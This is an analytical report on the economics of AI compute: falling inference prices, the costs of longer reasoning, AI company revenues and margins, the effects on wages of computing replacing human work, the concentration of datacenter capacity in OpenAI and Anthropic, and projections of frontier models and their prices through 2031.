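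A model with open weights may still be far too large for a private buyer to run. Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has 32. That is enough for at most about 60 billion parameters at four bits each. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models such a card could run matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

That lag varies with the skill. Phi 4 takes up about 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it runs on an ordinary gaming computer. It matched GPT-4o's scores in science and mathematics within seven months of GPT-4o's release. But it didn't reach the 86 percent that GPT-4, by then 21 months old, had scored on MMLU. A small model can learn to reason through a mathematics problem, but it has less room to store facts. Skills that depend on broad knowledge may therefore take much longer to reach home computers than one would expect from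 reasoning benchmarks.

Once a model that runs on a home computer has an ability, people can use that ability without a datacenter, and its price can't rise above the cost of a graphics card and electricity. New datacenters matter most for abilities that only very large models have.

### Does longer reasoning cancel the savings?

These price declines are all for abilities that some model already had. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that each new ability costs more per use when it first appears than the last one did. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) separates two effects of reinforcement learning. The training makes a model somewhat better with the same amount of reasoning, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in Ord's example. Ord attributes most of the improvement to the longer reasoning.

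Reinforcement learning added perhaps 1 percent to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But reasoning 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive, and the developer can't spread that cost over more users.

Ord then estimates how well each kind of spending works, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing when answering questions raised o1's score on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much training. Later comparisons fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

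Such increases in reinforcement learning were affordable while it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord expected that point to come soon and concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that this would require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which would raise the cost of use by orders of magnitude too.

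In his reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that a new ability can be very expensive at first and that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer output useful. He disputes that the cost stays high, because distillation produces smaller models with the same skill, better serving software makes each token cheaper, and developers can train models to reason more concisely. Denain estimates that together these cut the cost of a given ability five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

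Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were about three times as expensive, at $14 per million compared with $4.40, so the cost of the output tokens fell from about $190 to $70. He rounds this to a threefold saving in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the bottom of his range.

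Denain also doubts that Ord's estimates of the returns to training will hold. Ord derived them from slopes on a few charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and in published experiments a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small expense.

He concedes that models below a certain size may never become good general agents, however well developers train them. He adds that distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be larger than the real one. He considers Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 9- to 900-fold especially vulnerable to this problem.

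Denain's argument is mostly about a buyer who wants a fixed ability and can wait, while Ord's is mostly about one who always wants the newest ability. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a related post in which Ord suggests that the cost of AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Denain points out that every model in that comparison was the best available when it came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same task became later.

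Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of record scores rose while the cost of any given score fell, which supports both men's claims. They also estimated that if buyers had spent the same amount on each benchmark run, scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved only about half as fast, which supports Ord. Spending made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

The evidence from 2026 models is mixed. Fable 5.1 used more output tokens per task than its predecessor, in line with Ord's prediction, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra used substantially fewer than earlier models in several evaluations.

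If Ord is right about new abilities, datacenter construction matters more than the price of old abilities suggests. Longer reasoning is almost entirely decoding, so answers 30 times as long need at least 30 times as much decoding capacity for the same number of questions. In Epoch AI's May projection, the world's serving capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. At that rate, capacity would take nearly three years to grow 30-fold without better software.

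## What happens to spending, work and market power when capable models are inexpensive to run?

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, yet many companies' AI bills have gone up. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, explains why with an example. If the price of a given amount of AI work drops from $1 to 10 cents, but an agent that plans, calls tools and checks its own work uses 50 times as much, the job's cost rises from $1 to $5.

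### How buyers respond to lower prices

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) defines for very small price changes:

elasticity = percentage increase in quantity ÷ percentage decrease in price

Total spending rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. For a large price change, the simplest assumption is that the elasticity stays constant. If the price falls by a factor of r, the quantity then grows by a factor of r raised to the power of the elasticity. A tenfold price cut would have these effects:

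| Elasticity | Quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by 68 percent |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

A company can badly misjudge how much AI it will use. Watkins reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months because a coding agent had spread to 5,000 engineers at $500 to $2,000 each per month. That is $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total, and Uber was spending its budget at three times the planned rate. The overrun is evidence of high elasticity only if the tool had become cheaper. Uber's engineers may simply have found it more useful than their managers expected.

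Such mistakes are likely with agents. Watkins cites a study of eight frontier models in which coding tasks used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat request. The same task could use 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another, and the models' estimates of their own token use were consistently too low.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's staff presumably don't pay those prices, so this may be how demand grows when a budget doesn't limit it. The growth can't continue for long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply use by 4,096.

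The elasticity of demand is hard to calculate from industry totals. Tokens processed worldwide have been growing about tenfold a year, while Zhang and colleagues found that the price of fixed capability on OpenRouter fell 71 percent a year. If lower prices had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 1.9. If we instead use the average price buyers paid, which fell only 17 percent, it would be about 12. Neither figure is credible, because improving models and new customers would have increased demand even at constant prices.

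A better estimate requires a price change while everything else stays the same. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna came close, because the model was only three weeks old and didn't change. OpenAI can see how much more its customers used Luna afterwards. An economist with the same data would still have to subtract usage by customers who switched from other models, and account for the two cheap models Google released that month.

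Some buyers are probably much more sensitive to price than others. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers as the most sensitive, followed by users of consumer chatbots, companies that build AI into their software, and finally systems that need continuous answers, such as industrial robots. This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. If late datacenters leave the market with 10 percent fewer tokens than expected, the price has to rise by about 5 percent to bring demand down to supply when the elasticity of demand is 2, but by 23 percent when it is 0.5. The same delay could therefore raise prices by much more as more companies come to depend on AI.

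### How much the AI companies earn

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion. The total mixes two accounting methods, because when a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

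Growth has probably slowed since the spring. By You and Bye's figures, the combined total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, only slightly above the $65 billion rate Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July. Mowshowitz believes growth picked up again in the fourth quarter.

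You and Bye offer two readings of the 2026 boom. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness, as ChatGPT did in 2022. If so, growth should slow once most programmers have adopted them. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new uses, so that growth continues as long as the models improve. You and Bye note that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't treat this as a forecast, but it implies that within that time either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

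### Can a model earn back its cost before a rival overtakes it?

Selling more tokens doesn't guarantee a profit, because a frontier model may have only a few months to pay for itself. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated GPT-5's finances while it was OpenAI's flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Since OpenAI doesn't publish results for each model, the estimate includes everything the company sold in that period.

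OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or about 30 percent of revenue. (A March 2026 revision of the study lowered this margin after new information about serving costs.) Staff cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research or Microsoft's share of revenue, which was reportedly 20 percent.

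OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, two and a half times the gross profit it made from serving models during GPT-5's four months as flagship. At that rate of $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have had to remain the flagship for ten months to cover the spending. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

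The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge. GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research on reasoning models, and later models benefited from work on GPT-5. The margin also depends on OpenAI's decision to serve people for free. By their figures, free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025. Paying users brought in about $13.1 billion that year and cost around $4.5 billion to serve, a margin of roughly 65 percent. When models are cheap to serve, a company can therefore choose between higher profits and a larger free service.

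The table shows how quickly the balance between Anthropic's revenue and its total computing bill, including training, can change. The 2025 figures are near-year-end projections collected by Epoch AI, and the third-quarter bill comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

| Period | Revenue | Computing bill | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
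| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment caused by Anthropic's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, and Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

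Anthropic's future obligations are much larger. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so it needs to keep releasing models that customers will pay well for.

### What is a month's delay worth?

Anthropic's profit from serving customers gives it a strong reason to open datacenters early. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an estimate by The Information for a site that Hut 8 is building near Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The site will draw 330 megawatts and provide Anthropic with 245 megawatts of usable computing from the second quarter of 2027. Opening it a month early and using it only to serve customers could bring in an extra $1.3 billion of revenue, while renting the chips for that month would cost about $200 million.

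The revenue estimate of $1.3 billion is high. It implies about $64 million per megawatt per year, whereas SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put Anthropic's highest revenue at $50 million per megawatt. Parekh also notes that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If it divides its computing at this site the same way, less than a third will go to serving customers. But even a third of the estimated revenue is about $430 million, more than twice the rent for the entire site.

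A late opening has the opposite effect, and the contract determines how the loss is divided. If Anthropic pays rent only after delivery, it loses sales but saves the rent. The owner, however, may already have bought the chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware and a five-year life, 245 megawatts of idle hardware loses about $106 million of its value each month.

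The tokens also become less valuable while the site is delayed. With prices for a given level of ability falling 71 percent a year, a six-month delay means selling the same model's output for about 46 percent less. A company can avoid much of that loss by serving a newer model, but only if it has one and customers want it.

Parekh cites an energy analyst's estimate that a datacenter serving models for the most advanced AI companies could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour for electricity and still earn a return, compared with a typical wholesale price of $50. Developers will therefore pay far more than the usual price to get power sooner. A company that can afford expensive gas turbines, as SpaceXAI could at Colossus 2, may open a datacenter months before one that waits for a grid connection.

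### Why the cost of computing could limit pay

For an employer, the price of tokens also determines whether a machine or a person is the cheaper way to get something done. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, works out what this means for wages if computers can eventually do every kind of work. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), each task can be done by a person or by a certain amount of computing. If one hour of a person's work takes c units of computing to replace, and each unit is worth A in its best alternative use, then in the long run:

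hourly wage ≤ A × c

If a worker's wage were higher than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, an employer would use computers instead. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the work frees that computing for something else.

Apple's reported limit of $300 a day would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If an agent could do everything a particular engineer does in a day with that many tokens, the engineer's pay could not stay much above $300 a day, or $75,000 a year for 250 working days. If the same work later cost a tenth as much, the ceiling would fall to $7,500 a year. No current evidence shows that 5 million tokens a day can replace an engineer, so this example illustrates the mechanism and isn't a salary forecast.

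A shortage of datacenters would keep the ceiling higher. In Restrepo's formula, the value of computing is what it could earn elsewhere, which can be far more than it costs to run. If an AI company earns $50 million a year from a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million, using that megawatt to replace a worker means giving up the $50 million. New datacenters would lower this value as they met demand from the most profitable uses.

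Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and live entertainment may be supplementary. He shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Total output then becomes:

output = A × (computing + human work measured in units of computing)

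This formula applies when all work is a bottleneck. Human work stays limited while computing keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. People can still do all the supplementary work, but its wages are also below the cost of automating it.

### When do wages fall?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The result depends on whether the supply of machines keeps up with the number of tasks they can do.

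Suppose the economy has enough machines to do the work of three people for every actual worker. If machines can do 60 percent of tasks, each of those tasks gets twice as much work as each task that only people can do. Human work is scarcer, so a person earns more than a machine that does the same amount of work. At 75 percent, every task gets the same amount of work, and people and machines earn the same. Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines on the same tasks, and wages fall to what a machine would earn.

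They simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of tasks each period, with some always left | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of difficult ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

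AGI here means artificial general intelligence, a system that can do every task a person can. In the last scenario, wages recover once investment has supplied enough machines for all the tasks they can do, because human work on the remaining tasks becomes scarce again. More datacenters can therefore raise pay for work that computers can't do and lower the maximum pay for work that they can.

Restrepo agrees that the cause of the delay matters. If AI can already do a job but a construction bottleneck keeps computing scarce, automation proceeds gradually, which gives workers more warning and time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and a research breakthrough suddenly makes a job automatable, wages for that skill can drop at once.

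### How far do these arguments apply?

Both arguments assume that computing can substitute for a person's work at some finite cost. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this holds for professional sport, where spectators pay to see human effort. Korinek and Suh make a similar exception for priests and judges, whose jobs society may choose to reserve for humans. If there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

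Physical work is a greater difficulty in the near term. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a task requires, and counts their energy use as part of the computing. An employer who wants to replace a plumber would have to buy and maintain a robot as well as pay for tokens, so cheaper tokens alone might hardly change the plumber's wage.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than in a world without AI. He reasons that if they earned less, some of them could set up a separate economy and produce as they did before, and in an efficient market they would. But they could only do this if they could still get land, energy and materials. Korinek and Suh find that if some essential resource is in fixed supply, wages eventually fall to the level of machines even if people always have some tasks to themselves.

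Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers already benefit from partial automation. These workers could lose from the rest of the transition even if he is right about the transition as a whole. The average also leaves out large differences between people whose skills computers can replace and those whose skills they can't.

Adoption may be slow even when the technology works. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that estimated people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language model prices have been falling faster than that, but employers also have to connect the models to their systems and check the results.

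Some of their other evidence for a slow transition is now out of date. In 2025 they noted that the best AI had scored only 16 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 62 percent for the average person, and suggested that AI might need many orders of magnitude more computing to catch up. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize. They also noted that ordinary processors had improved by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, down from 52 percent two decades earlier. But the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023.

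### How many engineers could the chips support?

Software engineers are a useful test of whether computing is scarce enough to slow automation, because their work needs no robots. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million output tokens per second when each request had 128,000 input tokens. At 5 million tokens a day for each heavy user:

500 million tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 5 million tokens = 8.6 million users

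At that intensity, this fleet could support fewer than a third of the world's 30 million software engineers. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Heavy users supported |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 million |
| Everyone works during the same eight hours | 2.9 million |
| Each user needs 1 million tokens a day, about the average at Meta | 43 million |
| Each request has 25,000 input tokens | 104 million |

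Five million tokens a day, or 58 per second around the clock, is a lot for one person. An agent writing 35 tokens per second would need more than 24 hours to produce that many, so a user at this level would have several agents running at once. Keeping the agents' conversations in memory would let the same chips serve more people, but with a model larger than Kimi K2.6 they would serve fewer.

If serving capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected, the fleet could support all 30 million engineers at the original intensity after about a year. It would then need to keep growing as engineers found more uses for agents and other professions adopted them. Epoch AI's more recent *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. That would be one to six agents for every software engineer, but far too few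 for every office worker in the world to have one.

### What employers have done so far

The companies that use AI most intensively have continued to hire. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI grew from about 3,000 employees in mid-2025 to 4,000 by the end of the year. At Uber, which spends $6,000 to $24,000 a year per engineer on AI, the technology looks more like an expensive tool than a replacement for engineers, since the number of users grew along with the bill.

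Epoch AI found that Anthropic earned about $14 million of revenue per employee in 2026 and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Epoch AI suggests that the companies' own use of AI may have made their staff more productive. Another explanation is that much of the revenue goes to datacenter owners. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing, which requires few of its own employees.

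This evidence is a poor guide to employment elsewhere. Demand for these companies' products is growing so fast that they might hire more people even if each employee now did the work of several. A law firm or an accounting department with a fixed amount of work could use the same tools to employ fewer people. Korinek and Suh's model allows for both results, because automation raises wages at first and lowers them only after enough work has been automated.

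### Will two companies control most of the world's computing?

The profit that makes AI companies want datacenters early also lets them outbid other users. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rented from others. A company that earns $50 million per megawatt can offer $25 million in rent and still make a large profit, so it can outbid a company that earns $20 million.

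According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Dylan Patel expects the two companies to take 70 to 80 percent of new computing capacity in 2028 and to have over 100 gigawatts between them. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* gives his forecast for the world's annual additions, which makes it possible to check the total:

| Year | Added worldwide | Share for the two companies | Their additions |
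|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | About a third | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | Up to half | Up to 25 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 70 to 80 percent | 49 to 56 GW |

Together with the 3.3 gigawatts they had at the end of 2025, this comes to about 90 gigawatts. If the whole world had around 20 gigawatts then, the two companies would have slightly more than half of the total by the end of 2028. Their share of useful capacity would be larger because newer chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. The conclusion depends heavily on the forecast for 2028. If their share of additions stayed at half that year, they would have only about 43 percent of the world's power capacity.

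Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of operating AI computing at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration, it assumes that their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Starting from 20 percent, they would have about 47 percent after three years and about 80 percent after five. They could not keep growing faster than the world after that, because other users would have little computing left for them to take over. Maintaining fourfold growth would then require investment in datacenters to more than double every year.

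Contracts signed so far fall well short of Dylan Patel's forecast. Parekh cites a projection that Anthropic will have just over 15 gigawatts in 2028, about what it has committed to rent. That is less than a third of the 50 gigawatts that Patel's forecast implies for each company. Anthropic can still sign more leases, but if construction takes as long as it did from 2023 to 2026, builders would need to start most of the new sites by early 2027.

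Money could also run short. In Dylan Patel's model, the AI industry invests about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029 and borrows more than $5 trillion of it. 许 reports that Patel expects this borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone else, including heavily indebted governments. Lenders could slow the process if they doubted future AI revenue.

Anthropic rents much of its computing from customers that also compete with it, according to an article in The Register quoted by Tsai. Those companies can raise the rent when a lease ends or keep the next datacenter for themselves. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns while it is scarce and ordinary returns once the economy has accumulated enough of it. Until then, the owners of chips and powered buildings can capture a good part of the profit that Anthropic and OpenAI would otherwise make.

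### What cheap open models change

Watkins compares AI with cars, where last year's model is cheaper than this year's, though he thinks an AI "model year" lasts closer to three months. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use their computing capacity to control access to abilities that are a year old.

Anthropic and OpenAI still took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to an analysis by The Information cited in The Decoder. China's six leading AI companies, which make many of the best open models, earn about 10 percent as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to Epoch AI. These figures exclude the savings of people who run open models on their own machines, and a lower price brings in less revenue for the same amount of use. Open models can therefore have a small share of revenue but a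 large share of tokens.

Some buyers also have reasons to pay more. Watkins notes that the cheapest capable models are increasingly Chinese, and that using one through its developer's service can place a company's data under foreign law. A hospital may need proof that a supplier meets medical privacy rules. It can run an open model on its own servers, but then it has to provide the hardware and take responsibility for security.

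Open models still need chips, so the two largest companies can affect the price of using these models by outbidding the firms that host them for chips. If a host had to rent chips at the rate implied by Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, its computing would cost more than twice as much as running its own GB200 racks. Competition between hosts would keep their margins low, but it couldn't keep the price of tokens below that cost for long.

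However, efficient models need so little hardware that a small part of the world's supply can run many copies of them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 80 percent of those chips, the rest could still run hundreds of millions of agents. Control of computing would then give the two companies much more power over new abilities that only large models have than over those that smaller models can already match.

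Watkins thinks the outcome depends on how long frontier models keep their advantage over open ones. If open models catch up within a year and any remaining difference hardly matters for practical work, AI becomes an ordinary input that every company can buy. If the gap stays at 18 months or more, access to the best models becomes a strategic resource, like capital, that smaller organisations may be unable to afford. In Restrepo's analysis, most income eventually goes to the owners of computing. He suggests that governments could redistribute it through a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource like land and share the returns.

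## When are the next levels of capability likely to become cheap?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. If the price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, the price of that ability should fall to $1 and $5 between October 2027 and February 2028. The timing of stronger models is harder to predict, because they may need hardware that builders haven't installed yet. Nesov has made projections through 2031 for that hardware and the models it could support.

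### Nesov's projection for 2027 to 2031

Nesov expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to control 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2026 and 10 gigawatts a year later. For later years he follows SemiAnalysis' estimate of worldwide AI computing, which gives about 17 gigawatts in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030.

From 2027 on, the developer uses 25 to 30 percent of this for three months to pretrain its next model. It trains on older chips where it can, so the newest racks are free to serve customers. For instance, a 2028 model could train on three gigawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and then run on Rubin Ultra.

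| Year of model | Company's computing, end of previous year | Training operations | Nvidia hardware in bulk use | Total parameters | Most the hardware can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | GB200 and GB300 | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | Rubin | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | Rubin Ultra | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
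| 2029 | 17 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | Feynman, first year | 650 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 10²⁹ | Feynman, second year | 790 trillion | 2.9 quadrillion |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | Feynman or its successor | 1.4 quadrillion | 2.9 quadrillion or more |

The 2028 model gets 15 times as many training operations as the 2026 one. Higher sparsity should double the effect of those operations, but a shortage of training text should offset some of that gain, so Nesov guesses the overall gain will be 20-fold. He expects the 2028 model to be ahead of Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 is ahead of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-range model from autumn 2025. He expects a smaller improvement from 2028 to 2031, because the 2031 model gets only 11 times as many operations as the 2028 one and no further gain from sparsity.

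### Why memory stops being the limit in 2028

Nesov assumes Rubin Ultra comes in a new rack called Kyber with 110 terabytes of memory, more than five times as much as a GB300 rack. Kyber's chips can read all of its memory in about a third of the time GB300 chips take to read theirs, so a company can run a model across four racks in sequence instead of on a single rack. The largest model the hardware can serve at a comfortable speed therefore grows from 20 trillion parameters to 442 trillion in two years.

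The models don't grow as fast. When text is plentiful, the best number of active parameters rises only with the square root of the training budget, because the developer spends the rest on more text. A 15-fold larger budget would mean about four times as many active parameters. In Nesov's scenario, the developer also raises sparsity from 8 to 30, and the model still needs only 54 percent of the available memory. From then on, a company that wants a bigger model needs a bigger training cluster, and more memory per rack would mainly make the model faster.

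Scarce text makes the models larger than this reasoning suggests. At Nesov's ratio of 240 training tokens per active parameter, the 2028 budget would suit 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that he thinks exist. He divides the shortfall equally between two remedies, each a factor of √4.5, or 2.1. The model reads the same text 2.1 times, and it has 2.1 times as many active parameters:

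3.7 trillion × 2.1 ≈ 7.9 trillion active parameters

7.9 trillion × 30 ≈ 240 trillion total parameters

With enough text, the 2028 model would have about 110 trillion parameters. By 2031 the text shortfall is 15-fold, and the model is about four times as large as it would be with unlimited text. Nesov's rule for splitting the shortfall comes from a loose reading of one paper.

### What a 2028 model might cost

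Nesov bases the price estimate on Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and assumes that it has 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model has about six times as many, so each input token needs about six times as much arithmetic.

That arithmetic also gets cheaper. A Rubin compute die (a chip package contains two) does 3.5 times as many four-bit operations per second as one in a GB200. But a Rubin rack draws 225 kilowatts instead of 140, and Nesov guesses that a gigawatt of datacenter will cost 20 percent more. An hour on each die then costs about 1.9 times as much:

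3.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.8 times cheaper per operation

6 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 3.3 times the cost per token

This gives $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. A request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would cost 43 cents, compared with 10.4 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The output price is based more on convention than on calculation. Output cost depends largely on the size of the KV cache, which grows more slowly than the number of active parameters. Nesov assumes that companies will use the slack to allow longer conversations and will keep charging five times as much for output as for input.

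The input price depends heavily on Nesov's assumptions about how much text is available. With plentiful text, the 2028 model would have less than half as many active parameters, and the same calculation would give about $16 and $79. Starting from Fable 5.2's price instead of Mythos 5's would give $26 and $132. Nesov also suspects that Mythos 5 sells at a gross margin above 70 percent, which would leave plenty of room for competition to lower the price.

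Higher hardware costs could raise the estimate. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which roughly covers calendar 2027. If a gigawatt of Rubin costs 40 percent more than a gigawatt of GB200, rather than 20 percent more, the estimate rises to about $39 for input.

Even $33 is not far above the $25 that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

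### Will the sites be ready?

Epoch AI's list of planned sites has a gap of over a year after Colossus 2, followed by several much larger ones:

| Site | Company | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | User not known | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
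| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | January 2028 | 2.0 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1.7 million |

From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would double about every ten months, compared with every seven months since 2024. This fits Nesov's figure for 2027, which assumes that a developer trains that year's model on one gigawatt. His 2028 model needs three gigawatts of Blackwell chips, or about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of computing to power. Hyperion is the only site on the list that large, and it belongs to Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to train across several sites, which SpaceX found difficult, or use less computing. A three-month run starting in January 2028 would end in April at the earliest, with reinforcement learning still to follow, so mid-2028 would be early for such a model to go on sale.

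The total of 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 is harder to check. Epoch AI gives dated capacities for some OpenAI sites, including ones shared with Microsoft, and these add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. That is roughly 4 gigawatts at Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity. OpenAI would need most of the remaining capacity to come from smaller rentals and from five more US Stargate sites, in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas, Wisconsin and Ohio, which had no opening dates when Epoch AI compiled its list.

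FutureSearch, which publishes automated forecasts, expects OpenAI to have about 2.2 gigawatts at the end of 2027. That is too low, because OpenAI had already disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, before most of Abilene opened. FutureSearch seems to have counted little besides the Stargate sites. Its evidence about delays is more useful. It reports waits of up to five years for a transformer in some markets and four to seven years for a grid connection in the busiest datacenter regions, and it reports that 40 to 50 percent of the American datacenters planned for 2026 face delays. OpenAI has also cancelled or paused sites in Britain and Norway.

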